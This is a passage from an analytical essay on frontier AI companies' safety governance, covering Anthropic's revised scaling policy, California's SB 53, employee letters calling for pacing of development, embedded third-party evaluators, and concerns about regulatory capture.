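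SB 53 did not prevent this revision. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". But the law binds Anthropic to its separate compliance plan, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic abandoned the promise publicly, which suggests that publicity alone is a weak restraint when rivals have made no equivalent promise.

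### A race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". In this argument, the company must build frontier models itself to study the most dangerous systems and show that protecting them is affordable. Customers, recruits and legislators will then press its rivals to match it, and governments can eventually require every company to do what the best one already does.

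The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence for this argument. Within about three years, one company's voluntary document had become a model for most of its competitors and part of the basis for laws on two continents. Legislators found the frameworks useful, which counts against the criticism that they are just public relations. Laws also apply to companies that would never have adopted a framework voluntarily.

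There is less evidence that rivals will match practices that could put them at a disadvantage. Publishing a framework takes little effort, but a company that pauses could lose its position. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI had already attached an exception to its own requirements. Companies either copied each other's loopholes as well as their safeguards, or arrived at them under the same pressure. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, without necessarily delaying a release.

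Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. He told Axios that the companies created the race themselves by stalling broad regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. This is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, although the version it endorsed mostly wrote existing practice into law.

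In the two-firm example, both firms rushed when customers saw only speed, although each would have earned more if both had tested. A promise to keep testing as long as the rival does could keep both careful, provided each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's conditional promises also require "strong evidence" of its competitors' safety measures, which hardly anyone outside those companies could supply at present.

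### Resignations, letters and a failed dismissal

Employees have more power at an AI company than in most industries, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily join a rival. They have not always used that power to push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board never described the dispute as one about safety, but it had the formal authority to remove a chief executive and could not make the dismissal last without the staff's support. Posen's critics foresaw the same problem for a maverick officer with few followers.

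Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI then left. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them within about a week. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

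Kokotajlo's case fits Posen's theory well. A dissenter supplied information that outsiders lacked, the press used it, and management backed down on a rule it had been enforcing. Leike's departure brought no comparable change. One difference is that a reporter could see what was wrong with a contract by reading it, whereas the share of computing power a safety team should get is a matter of judgment.

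The departures also influenced legislation. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees who report catastrophic risks, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not be covered. Anthropic's policy now includes some protections, such as anonymous reporting and a promise not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

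The largest staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures that evening (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

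Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, and the company issued a statement in support. The idea predated the July break-in, since Anthropic had called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause development, but the break-in probably brought the letter more signatures and attention.

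In September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) followed with proposals for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

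The nuclear operators' institute is a closer parallel than any of the military theories to chief executives asking the government to restrain them. Its members accepted supervision on the understanding that their competitors would be supervised too. In Posen's theory, politicians use a dissenter to overrule an organization's leaders, but here the leaders are asking for the order. In Rosen's, reformers change promotions and authority within their own service, while the executives ask outsiders to act in their letter.

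AI companies can also slow down alone, at least briefly. Axios reports that Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Anthropic paused part of its training for weeks that summer. Both companies remained among the leaders. A pause of many months could well be different, but a company that has survived a short one can't plausibly say that competition rules out any delay.

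Rosen would probably look at who inside the companies can say no. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release and makes sure safety work gets enough resources. But the officer and the chief executive decide together whether the risks have been adequately assessed. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the oversight trust must also approve. The policy gives safety staff a formal role in these decisions, but it does not show whether someone who delayed a profitable model would still be promoted.

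### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

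All three kinds of pressure may have contributed. The accord signed at the White House in September included a promise of external audits. OpenAI acted soon after its closest rival. Within Anthropic, Amodei and others had been arguing for outside review, and 1,300 employees of AI companies had just asked for better ways to govern the technology. The break-ins also gave both companies their own reason to act. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a break-in that an earlier search had missed.

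The dates suggest that Anthropic's change began as internal reform. Its February 2026 policy called for outside experts to review its risk reports, and in April the company gave the oversight trust power to demand such a review. Both steps came before the break-ins became public and before the accord. But the policy required a review only for highly capable models whose published reports left out important information, and Anthropic described the practice as an experiment. Giving six people employee-like access was a large step beyond that, and it came after a summer of failures and political attention.

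OpenAI's agreements followed both the accord and Anthropic's announcement, so their timing doesn't show whether government pressure or rivalry led to them. The other signers may provide a better test. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX hire auditors by December 31 but give them little access, the deadline will have produced little more than contracts. If they copy Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which the accord doesn't require, rivalry or imitation will be a more likely explanation than government pressure.

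Terms of access matter because an evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show can't learn much. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which was the best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, which the leading developers should reach soon, requires more confidential information and a review of the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. An employee-like position inside Anthropic could take METR to the second level, depending on which meetings and records METR's staff may see.

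The other condition is that auditors be independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which have since gained places inside AI companies. They therefore have an interest in auditing becoming common, but they also know better than most people how little companies disclose without audits.

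Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates METR's independence. An examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't send him away or decide what he may look at, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The arrangement is still a bigger change than a written policy, because it gives outsiders information that only employees had, though it hasn't yet given them authority over a release.

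### Regulatory capture and outside incentives

When companies propose rules for themselves, critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The usual argument is that large companies like expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them.

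The American laws give limited support to that version. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing small developers. But a rule that let officials block dangerous training could still protect the leaders if it made catching up harder for newcomers. Amodei's proposals would deserve this scrutiny even if he is sincere, because his company is already at the frontier.

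The opposite danger is that companies support regulation to keep it weak, and the evidence for this is stronger. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and the rules that applied before training, and the industry lobbied to soften it further. New York then moved its own law toward California's. People also move between writing the rules and working for the companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its thirteen writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which don't show that anyone's advice was biased. Few people have the necessary expertise, so a government that refused to hire or consult them would know less about what it was regulating.

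Despite this dispute, companies and their critics partly agree on the need for outside oversight. Anthropic concludes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Kroll and colleagues explain that leaving this to the companies is risky because people under pressure to improve a product come to see safety work as a source of cost and delay, and may end up following risk-management procedures for their own sake. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had a similar problem while its members assessed themselves.

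*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends incentives that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Insurers could state whether they cover damage caused by AI, so that a company with poor safety practices has to pay more or go without cover. A separate body, using government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could refuse to buy AI for uses such as defense and health care unless an independent auditor had examined the developer. A government customer can put heavy pressure on an AI company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, although the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.
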